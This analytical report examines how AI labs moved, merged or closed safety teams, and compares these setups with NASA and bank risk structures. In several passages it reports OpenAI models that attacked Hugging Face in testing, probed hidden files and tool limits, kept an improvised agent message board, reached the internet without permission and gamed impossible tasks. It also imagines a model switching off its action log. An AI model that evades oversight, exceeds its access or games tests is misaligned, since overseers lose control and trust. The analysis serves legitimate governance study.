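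Brundage thought that labs neglect safety partly because of their incentives. In a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted, he wrote that the difficulties of making and verifying credible commitments about safety "further incentivize corner-cutting". Careful testing takes time and money. If a lab can't check whether its rivals are testing as carefully, it has to allow for the possibility that they aren't and that its own care puts it at a disadvantage. Its rivals reason in the same way. Brundage thought companies were cutting corners both on familiar problems, such as biased or invented answers, and on preventing catastrophes.

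Brundage was describing the whole industry rather than OpenAI alone, but he did not claim that OpenAI was more careful than its rivals. Some observers concluded that OpenAI's executives had stopped listening to his policy advice, though he did not give that as his reason for leaving. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

The team's economists went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

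Kolter told the court in 2026 that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is easy to believe for technical projects, because researchers can take an experiment with them to a new team. Judging whether the whole company is ready for AGI is more likely to lapse, because if it is nobody's main task, the people who used to do it will probably spend their time on whatever their new managers need.

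### Mission Alignment

Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the Mission Alignment team. Altman gave him the job of working across the company to make sure its different parts, including its culture, supported its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the same day that she was leaving.

The mission alignment team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed it in the previous few weeks and transferred its seven employees. Other accounts put the number at six or seven. Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had given the team's members other roles, so nobody disputes the closure.

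Sources disagree more about what the team was for. OpenAI called it a support function that explained the company's mission, while much of the press called it an alignment research team. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) described its focus as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and attributed this description to OpenAI. TNW called the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo said it seemed to be.

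OpenAI's description is probably closer to the truth. Altman's announcement gave Achiam a company-wide role and did not mention a research programme. OpenAI had moved Superalignment's work into its research organisation four months before it created Mission Alignment, and the projects Achiam's team inherited came from AGI Readiness. Months after OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, Kolter listed a separate alignment team that was still helping to train models. The team's name helped to mislead the press, because it uses "alignment" to mean a company's agreement with its stated purpose.

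The closure therefore barely reduced OpenAI's technical alignment research, but the company lost a small group whose main job was to keep it focused on its purpose while it was growing quickly and preparing to go public. It is hard to check whether other employees do this work, though OpenAI could argue that all of them should.

Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, assigned to study how AI would change the world. He resigned in early July 2026, about five months later. Public criticism of the closure from the team's former members is hard to find.

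### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke's departure became public about four days after Achiam's. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of Safety Systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. According to TNW, his work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous abilities under the *Preparedness Framework*, and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training.

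WIRED first reported the story on 10 July. It had seen a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese, while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement for Heidecke.

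Chen explained the change by writing that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If the people who choose a model's training methods and the people who test the result have different bosses, senior executives have to settle any disagreement between them. Under the new arrangement, Glaese could settle it herself, which saves time but means that senior executives may never hear about it.

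It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. WIRED reported that his departure followed the reorganisation, and Chen thanked him publicly without saying why he left. TNW counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If that is right, the change was less of a break with the past than some headlines suggested. But Glaese's position as the executive responsible for both alignment research and Safety Systems was new.

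A month later, in mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". OpenAI also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, in July, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who left in August after less than a year.

A source told Axios that the summer's executive departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Those departures included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark may not have been about safety. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly described the changes as a shift in the company's focus.

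### Preparedness before the summer of 2026

OpenAI set up Preparedness in October 2023, three months after Superalignment, to deal with catastrophic risks from models it was building or expected to build soon. The first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, published that December, gave the team the "on-the-ground work" of researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting these risks, and keeping the framework up to date. The team would send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, summarising the latest evidence and recommending changes so that the company could plan ahead.

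The team often changed leaders. After Aleksander Madry moved to research on AI reasoning, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. By April 2025 he had stepped down and taken what he described as an internship on an OpenAI team working on AI for healthcare. Obsolete reported that he wanted to return to programming after more than a decade away from it.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the new version of the framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. She also said OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation and brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired.

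A named head of Preparedness is hard to find for the months that followed. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would work within Safety Systems, leading the framework's technical strategy and carrying it out. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He was still in the post after the July merger, as Jackson Chen noted in his report on Heidecke's departure.

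Preparedness had apparently gone about ten months without a permanent head, and OpenAI had not treated the vacancy as the end of the team. The team was already part of Safety Systems, so its specialists would have been working under Heidecke, and then Jain, whether or not they had a head of their own.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's account of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reassigned the team's work to existing groups, with different groups responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks.

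OpenAI reportedly described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Brockman said that more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards, and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. A source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among employees that the company wasn't focused enough.

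OpenAI denied the central claim on 18 August, when a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI had not previously named the executive overseeing this work.

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the team's only change was that Scandinaro no longer led it. TNW left its original article unchanged but added OpenAI's denial above it and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. ETV Bharat carried the same statement from OpenAI in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published its update.

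These articles provide very little independent evidence. The ones that describe a closure rely on the Financial Times, which cites unnamed sources, and the ones that describe a denial rely on an OpenAI spokesperson. Engadget doesn't say where it learned that only the leadership had changed, but the claim appears directly after the company's statement.

Both sides agree that Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI, that OpenAI still does preparedness work, and that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. TNW reports that Scandinaro now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change.

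The Financial Times reports that the people doing this work now belong to other groups, while OpenAI says the team continues and its subject leaders report to Jain. Engadget's version goes further. It says the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head, which would mean OpenAI did not move anyone's duties to another group. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's talk of a restructuring, unless he was defending the wider merger of safety and research.

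The two main accounts may describe much the same arrangement. If a team's head leaves and its three specialists start reporting directly to the person above, a former member might well say that the company has broken up the team, while a spokesperson can truthfully say that the specialists are all still there. To decide which description is fairer, outsiders would need to know whether the specialists still plan their work together, share staff and a budget, and produce a joint assessment of each model. OpenAI hasn't published any of this. It hasn't named the three leaders either, so Scandinaro could be the one responsible for self-improvement.

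OpenAI is probably right that the work continued and that its specialists report to the same person, but its denial only partly answers TNW's worry that no single team now considers all the risks together. Jain is in a position to do that, but she also has to run the rest of Safety Systems. The danger is greatest when risks combine. A model might be slightly too weak at hacking to alarm the cybersecurity leader and slightly too weak at AI research to alarm the self-improvement leader, yet still be able to break out of a test environment and continue its own development. To notice this, someone has to read both assessments together and have enough time to think about them.

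### Who assesses the models now

OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August is the best evidence that it could still assess dangerous models. The warning came about a week after the reported closure, and later tests confirmed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement.

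The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's staff must therefore have been able to run difficult tests and interpret the results in the first week of August.

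OpenAI did not say which people or team did this work. The episode also concerned only cybersecurity, which had the full attention of OpenAI's leaders after the Hugging Face attack. That makes it poor evidence about biological risks or self-improvement, where a weaker assessment might go unnoticed for much longer.

On paper, Preparedness staff only collected evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group judged it. TNW gave the team more authority than that when it argued that, under the old structure, outsiders could hold a named team to account for the decision afterwards. The reported closure could have changed who collected and combined the evidence, but it did not by itself remove the Safety Advisory Group.

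The Safety Advisory Group was still part of the process in November. In its post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open how many decisions the group reviews. The post covers many stages before a release, so OpenAI could mean only that the group doesn't review smaller decisions.

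The group's membership is also uncertain. Agarwal, who chaired it in April 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, and a public announcement of who chairs it now is hard to find. Jain's position is clearer, since OpenAI no longer called her interim in its August statement and she spoke for the company in September when it withheld GPT-6.1. A specialist who thinks a model is too dangerous now reports to Jain, who reports to Glaese under the July arrangement. Glaese is also responsible for research.

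More of this may become public when OpenAI revises its *Preparedness Framework*. On the day it denied closing the Preparedness team, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It promised a revision that would bring together its safeguards for training and release, but did not say who would be responsible for the assessments. The outside assessors who joined in November may be able to find out, though they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

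## Safety teams moved or closed at Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

In late August 2026, about a week after OpenAI denied closing its Preparedness team, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind, the lab that builds its Gemini models. The team would join global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*. This gave Woo's report firmer support than the one about OpenAI. Google disputed only how the move would affect safety.

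### Google's responsibility team

Google planned the transfer for early September, as part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company. That effort had already changed who ran the lab. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff on 5 August that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would hand its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his responsibilities include Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. The announcement did not mention the responsibility team. Employees in London wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power from their office to its headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

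Members of the responsibility team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini developers were building. The team's tests for weapons risks and its studies of chatbot users are both easier with advance notice. For example, a researcher who knew that developers were about to let Gemini remember past conversations could study before launch whether users grew more attached to it, instead of only measuring the effect on the public afterwards. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the Journal's account, staff feared that less contact with developers would make it harder to ask the right research questions and detect threats. DIGITIMES adds that these included cybersecurity threats in new models.

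Some of them asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google may have had an ordinary reason, since letting people opt out of a reorganisation can leave a team half-staffed. But the requests suggest that the staff took the danger seriously enough to give up their current jobs.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This may be true, but Google did not answer the complaint about access, because it did not promise that the team would learn about new Gemini models as early as before.

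The only detailed account of what stayed in DeepMind is Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned online summary and a weak source. It says the lab kept its safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is probably one of these, since it studies how models behave and no report of the transfer mentions it. The summary also says the responsibility team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. If so, the team can still run large tests, but its researchers may not know what the developers plan to build next.

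The staff's worry about independence is harder to assess, because moving the team away from one conflict of interest brought it closer to another. In DeepMind, the team belonged to the organisation whose models it tested and whose head was also responsible for the Gemini app. Global affairs has no model to launch, but it has to defend Google's models to governments, and a finding that Gemini could help somebody make a chemical weapon would complicate that work.

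The change of manager may also be smaller than it looks. Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes a DeepMind vice president of global affairs who oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. So some of the lab's safety staff already reported to an executive who also ran policy. If the responsibility team was among them, it has moved from DeepMind's policy department to Google's. Its distance from the Gemini developers would then matter more than the kind of manager it has.

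Google has had an ethics team in global affairs before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a January 2024 report, is about Responsible Innovation (RESIN), a small team that had been the company's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, RESIN was part of the compliance office in global affairs. It had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, though a spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form. DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled ethical reviews of the most advanced models, including Gemini.

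Three months later, Google moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind and said it had also put other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group. Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". It is unclear how many of the 90 people who left DeepMind in 2026 had joined it through that move.

RESIN's history somewhat supports the fear of losing access, because the ethics team in global affairs was not the one reviewing Gemini. The comparison is loose because RESIN was much smaller and the responsibility team already has established tests that Google presumably still needs. Whether the team's results continue to reach the developers before each Gemini launch will be a better sign, but outsiders can't yet judge that.

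### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three existing teams into an internal research organisation called the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI models can do, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

Techzine describes examples of their earlier work. The red team had used Claude to search Firefox's source code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether the model could develop exploits for them without help. Societal Impacts had studied when employees let AI agents carry out tasks without direct human control. The economists publish an index of the business activities that customers automate with Claude.

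Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, for The Verge, that the Institute started with about 30 people, including some new hires. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it under the new title of head of public benefit. He had been head of public policy for more than five years. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the public policy team, which had tripled during 2025.

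The three teams kept their research topics and took on a larger public role. Anthropic wants the Institute to tell the public what the company learns while building its models, and to consult workers and industries that AI may displace. The Institute also started projects on forecasting AI progress and how powerful AI will affect the legal system. Clark told Field that the Institute would study emotional dependence on AI through large-scale social research, including interviews that Claude conducts with users. Anthropic's researchers had previously studied the types of conversation people had with Claude, but had spent less time asking people about their experiences.

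Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, joined the Institute to connect the economic research to model training and development, so her work could affect the models themselves. Most of the Institute's other work informs people outside the company and can change Claude only if Anthropic's developers act on it.

The red team's reporting line probably changed less than the announcement suggests. Columbia IGP's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) pictures the team's leader, Logan Graham, with Clark, who was then head of policy. The team had an unusual mandate to publicise its findings as well as evaluate models, so it may well have reported to Clark already. Clark's own job did change, since he no longer ran the department that promotes Anthropic's positions on export controls, energy and AI law. Anthropic was separating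 this research from its lobbying five months before Google put its responsibility team and its lobbyists in the same division.

The separation is only partial, because the Institute and the policy team belong to the same company, which Clark co-founded. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, has pointed out that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. A team with a mandate to publicise its work has a reason to look for striking results, and the company has a reason to prefer results that make its precautions look good.

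Clark gave Field a commercial argument for funding the Institute, saying that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its investment in safety as "not a cost center but a profit center". This should protect the budget when money is short, which was a real possibility that week. Anthropic had just sued the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk, and said hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were in danger. Clark said he had "no concerns" about funding, and that he had been considering the new role since November.

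The argument is less reassuring about research that would make customers trust Anthropic less. When Field asked what would happen to such findings, Clark said the co-founders had similar values about public disclosure, and that he and chief executive Dario Amodei had agreed the previous week that transparency was important despite the possible bad publicity. He also pointed to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which lets it pursue aims other than profit. None of this obliges the company to publish a particular result.

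The Institute also has no guaranteed share of computing power. Clark said Anthropic allocates compute week by week according to "what seems most important", except for the chips used for frontier pretraining. He didn't expect conflicts with commercial work.

Clark expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future, which would take it from 30 people to 240 in three years. Anthropic as a whole had recently grown faster, by about 170% a year, so the Institute would become a smaller part of the company if both rates continued.

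### Microsoft's and Meta's closures in 2023

Microsoft and Meta closed teams rather than moving them to new departments. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

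Microsoft reorganised the team in October 2022, leaving it with about seven people and transferring most of the others elsewhere in the company. According to Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft closed what remained of the team a few months later, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Cutting seven more salaries saved very little by comparison, so Microsoft probably closed the team more because of its priorities than because it needed the money.

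According to Platformer, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by imitating their styles. The team proposed safeguards, but employees said Microsoft had not adopted them when it began testing the tool with the public. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for its products, and said it had been adding people there and in product teams. It counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023 and more than 400 a year later, though a comparable count for 2026 is hard to find. These figures make it hard to argue that Microsoft had abandoned the subject, but only a little over a third of the people counted in 2023 worked on it full-time. Members of the former team had argued that designers needed somebody to help them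 apply the rules. The office and staff in product teams have taken over that work.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. The team, formed in 2019, worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Most of its members moved to Meta's generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

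This was a transfer, but it followed job losses. Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that layoffs and a restructuring had left the team much diminished. It also reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before putting its ideas into practice. Its members may therefore have gained influence over products by joining the people who built them, but lost a manager whose main concern was responsibility.

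Meta's safety arrangements in 2026 are poorly documented and hard to compare with its old Responsible AI team. Its small superintelligence safety group studies a subject that team was not set up to cover. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new product features for harm to users. Meta said people would still assess new and complex issues.

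### Departures from xAI

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, had so few safety staff that individual resignations mattered. In January 2026, CNN reported that several had left in the previous weeks. They included the head of product safety and the person who led safety work on post-training and reasoning.

Their departures became news because users were getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI had lost people with directly relevant experience just before it needed them, but the timing doesn't show that more staff would have prevented this. A small team could maintain filters that block such images, provided the company's leaders want them.

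The following month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Elon Musk, who controls the company, argued that it didn't need a separate safety department and that safety was everybody's job. The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect all its engineers to think about safety while having almost nobody who works mainly on it. It is unclear from Musk's answer who at xAI has the time to run difficult tests, or the authority to stop a launch when other engineers want to go ahead.

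It is uncertain how many people left and how many xAI has hired since. CNN may have counted a different group from the two or three people The Washington Post reported, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. A count for late 2026 is hard to find.

### Changes in staff, access and managers

In these cases, only Microsoft laid off a whole team. Meta cut jobs before it transferred the remaining staff. The causes of the known departures from xAI are unclear. Google and Anthropic moved people without any reported job cuts.

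| Company | Number of people | Access to unreleased models | Manager | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | About 90, with no reported cuts | Disputed | From DeepMind to global affairs | Transfer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 30, with growth planned | No reported loss | Jack Clark, now separate from public policy | Merger and expansion |
| Microsoft, 2022–2023 | About 30, then 7, then none | Ended with the team | Former members moved to other managers | Transfers, then layoffs |
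| Meta, 2023 | Layoffs before the break-up | Probably closer to products | Product and infrastructure managers | Layoffs, then transfers |
| xAI, 2025–2026 | Very few, with several departures | Unknown | Unknown | Departures |

Changes in headcount are the easiest to report but can be the least informative. Google's team could keep all 90 people and still become less useful if it learned about new models too late to influence them. Members of Meta's former team could have become more useful after Meta disbanded it, if they then took part in developers' decisions about what to build.

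The companies' explanations don't settle the matter, because almost any move can be justified as bringing a team closer to someone. Meta moved its staff closer to products in 2023. Google moved its teams closer to the models in 2024 and its responsibility teams closer to each other in 2026. Each move also took people further from other colleagues. A team that tests for weapons risks probably loses most by moving away from the developers, who are the first to know what a new model can do.

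## Separate safety units compared with safety staff inside research teams

OpenAI's leaders defended the July 2026 merger of safety and research as a way to bring safety staff closer to the developers. Mark Chen told WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". In August Greg Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to a Financial Times report cited by CTech.

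In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's change in its approach to security required "teams working together very tightly in a loop", and that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He did not mention the merger. A company in that position has a good reason to place its safety, security and alignment staff next to the developers, but it also has a reason to put pressure on those staff.

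### What embedded staff can do

The best evidence for embedding safety staff in research teams is the attack on Hugging Face, because some of its causes lay in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have encouraged the model to use similar methods in the hacking test that led to the attack.

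The design of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An assessor who receives a finished model may see that it cheats without learning why, whereas a researcher who works on the training can change the rewards or remove impossible tasks. OpenAI is taking the second approach by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely or pointing out that a task is broken.

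Embedding safety staff may also make their colleagues more willing to listen to them. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, made a case for the 2024 reorganisation, in which OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers into the wider research division rather than keep them "cloistered". TNW argued in 2026 that a central risk team can become a place where the company files warnings without acting on them, while the people who know the models best write none of the assessments.

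### What a separate unit protects

An embedded safety researcher's manager usually influences her pay, promotion and next project. If the manager's own success depends on releasing a strong model on time, the researcher takes a personal risk by recommending a delay. According to TNW, critics of the July merger made a similar argument about whole teams, saying that safety staff inside research have less leverage to delay or block a product.

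This objection is weaker when the manager is also responsible for safety, as Glaese is. But that role also lets her settle a disagreement without the chief executive hearing about it.

Duties can also go undone when nobody is responsible for them. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the company's package server failed in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the server and the hacking tests resumed, and within days the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

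Both mistakes came before the merger became public on 10 July, so embedding safety staff didn't cause them. OpenAI still had a separately managed safety division at the time, and it didn't prevent them. The company lacked someone whose job was to connect a strange observation in one team to an outage in another.

OpenAI's rules have become vaguer about who combines evidence about risks. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave that job to the Preparedness team, but the 2025 version omits the team from its list of who decides what. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still names a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, though OpenAI has not announced a successor to Dylan Scandinaro.

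Finally, objecting to a launch is an ordinary part of the job for a reviewer in a separate unit. An embedded researcher who objects delays the work of people she sits with every day, and many people will avoid doing that unless they are very sure.

### One warning on two routes

Suppose a tester runs a new coding model 200 times, ten days before its launch, and in six runs the model switches off the log of its actions. The cause could be a serious fault in the model or a badly designed test.

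In a separate unit, a tester who finds a fault tells the head of the unit, who isn't responsible for launching the model. The unit asks the developers what might have caused the fault and waits for an answer. The head then reports the result to an advisory group, which recommends a delay, a restriction or more tests, and the chief executive decides. The warning reaches the chief executive quickly but with little explanation, and the developers can reply that the unit has misunderstood the model.

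An embedded tester can look through the training data that afternoon. She may find that the model earned higher rewards when its logs were shorter, and a colleague may have a corrected version ready within days. That is a much better outcome, provided her manager thinks six runs out of 200 are worth the trouble. If he dismisses them as noise, she has to go to someone above him or drop the matter.

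At OpenAI, a warning on the research line would pass through a subject leader, Saachi Jain, Glaese and Mark Chen, in that order, before it reached the chief executive. The link between Glaese and Chen comes from aidatumpoint. If each of the four passed on an ambiguous warning 80% of the time, it would reach the chief executive in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. If it had to pass through only the head of a separate unit and an advisory group, it would get there in 0.8² = 64% of cases. A tester who could use both routes would get the warning through in 1 − (0.59 × 0.36) = 79% of cases.

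The 80% is invented, and the last sum assumes that people on the two routes decide independently, but colleagues who talk to each other don't. The second route is still worth having. OpenAI has kept something like it, because its *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret the results, before every covered launch. But if the people who compile the report work for the managers on the research line, one dismissive manager could block both routes.

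### NASA's safety organisation

Other industries have argued for decades about whether safety staff should work in separate units, but AI labs may have few people who remember those arguments. In an essay quoted by thezvi, David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework and later resigned, wrote that he had never knowingly met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe.

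The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers did not obtain any. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been left to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

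NASA had a separate safety organisation with its own name and staff, and its representatives attended the important meetings, but the board found that they contributed little. The organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and couldn't carry out its own detailed analyses. Its staff could either approve the engineers' work without properly checking it or argue in a committee against people who nearly always had more information.

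This history is evidence that a separate team is not enough, but it doesn't favour embedding either, because the board wanted more independence. It recommended a technical authority that would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

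The power to define an anomaly may have mattered most. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 earlier missions for which there were pictures, and because those shuttles had landed safely, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. AI developers need to guard against a similar habit. Models have found ways to cheat in training for at least a decade, mostly through harmless shortcuts, so a researcher could easily have treated the message board as another case of familiar cheating.

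### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three lines of defence. The operating teams that take the risks also manage them day to day. A risk oversight department sets standards and challenges the operating teams. Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the operating line, risk, compliance and similar specialists would oversee them, and an internal audit team would check both. He argued that this would expose risks that nobody was covering and give the board a source of information besides managers. He acknowledged that there was little good evidence on how well the model works.

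Schuett's scheme needs both embedded and independent staff, so a lab that follows it would not choose between them. Moving safety researchers into research teams strengthens the operating line. It becomes a problem if the lab also moves the overseers and still counts them as independent.

OpenAI's closest equivalents to risk oversight of its models are the Safety Advisory Group and the company's legal and compliance reviews. Anthropic's stress-testing team, which reviews the company's risk reports, has a similar role. Internal audit is the hardest function to identify. OpenAI's framework calls for regular audits of its security controls, but it is hard to find a public description of an internal team that audits the company's decisions about model risk. Outside assessors may do some of this work.

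After the financial crisis, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a report by the British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines of defence model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. An AI lab that adopted the same structure could have the same problems.

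### Where the comparisons fail

NASA's written requirements for the shuttle included one that the fuel tank should not shed debris that could damage the shuttle. An independent authority can enforce a rule like that. AI labs have much less to enforce, because researchers still disagree about what evidence would show that a model is aligned. A safety unit with the power to refuse to waive requirements would spend much of its time arguing about what those requirements should be.

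Expertise also goes out of date faster at an AI lab than it did at NASA. A shuttle engineer who moved to an oversight office could understand the vehicle well for years, but someone who moves away from model training may be out of date after two or three releases. This makes the case for embedding safety staff in research teams stronger at AI labs, and suggests that people in a separate unit should regularly spend time in research.

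The shuttle was also dangerous mostly in flight, so NASA could concentrate its checks on the launch. AI models can do damage before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a safety unit that could block only public releases would have had no power to stop those tests.

A lab can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, whereas NASA could not return Columbia to the launch pad after liftoff. This justifies more tolerance for minor faults in a hosted model, but not in one that people can download or that may already have broken into other computers.

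### The bodies above the teams

OpenAI has formal bodies above its teams, regardless of how those teams change. These bodies get their powers mainly from the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and from OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

| Body | Who sits on it | Powers on paper | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate for one-year terms | Reviews evidence, asks for more tests, recommends for or against a launch | Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it |
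| OpenAI leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Makes the final launch decision, accepts remaining risks, funds safeguards | The board can reverse its decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee and full board | Directors | Can demand reports, review decisions and delay a release | Relies heavily on what executives report |

The Safety Advisory Group has limited power. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't stop a launch by withholding its advice. Its chair settles disagreements within the group, but the leadership chooses the chair and can decline to reappoint any member after a year. To stay in the group, a member who often advises delay therefore depends on the goodwill of the leaders whose launches she delays.

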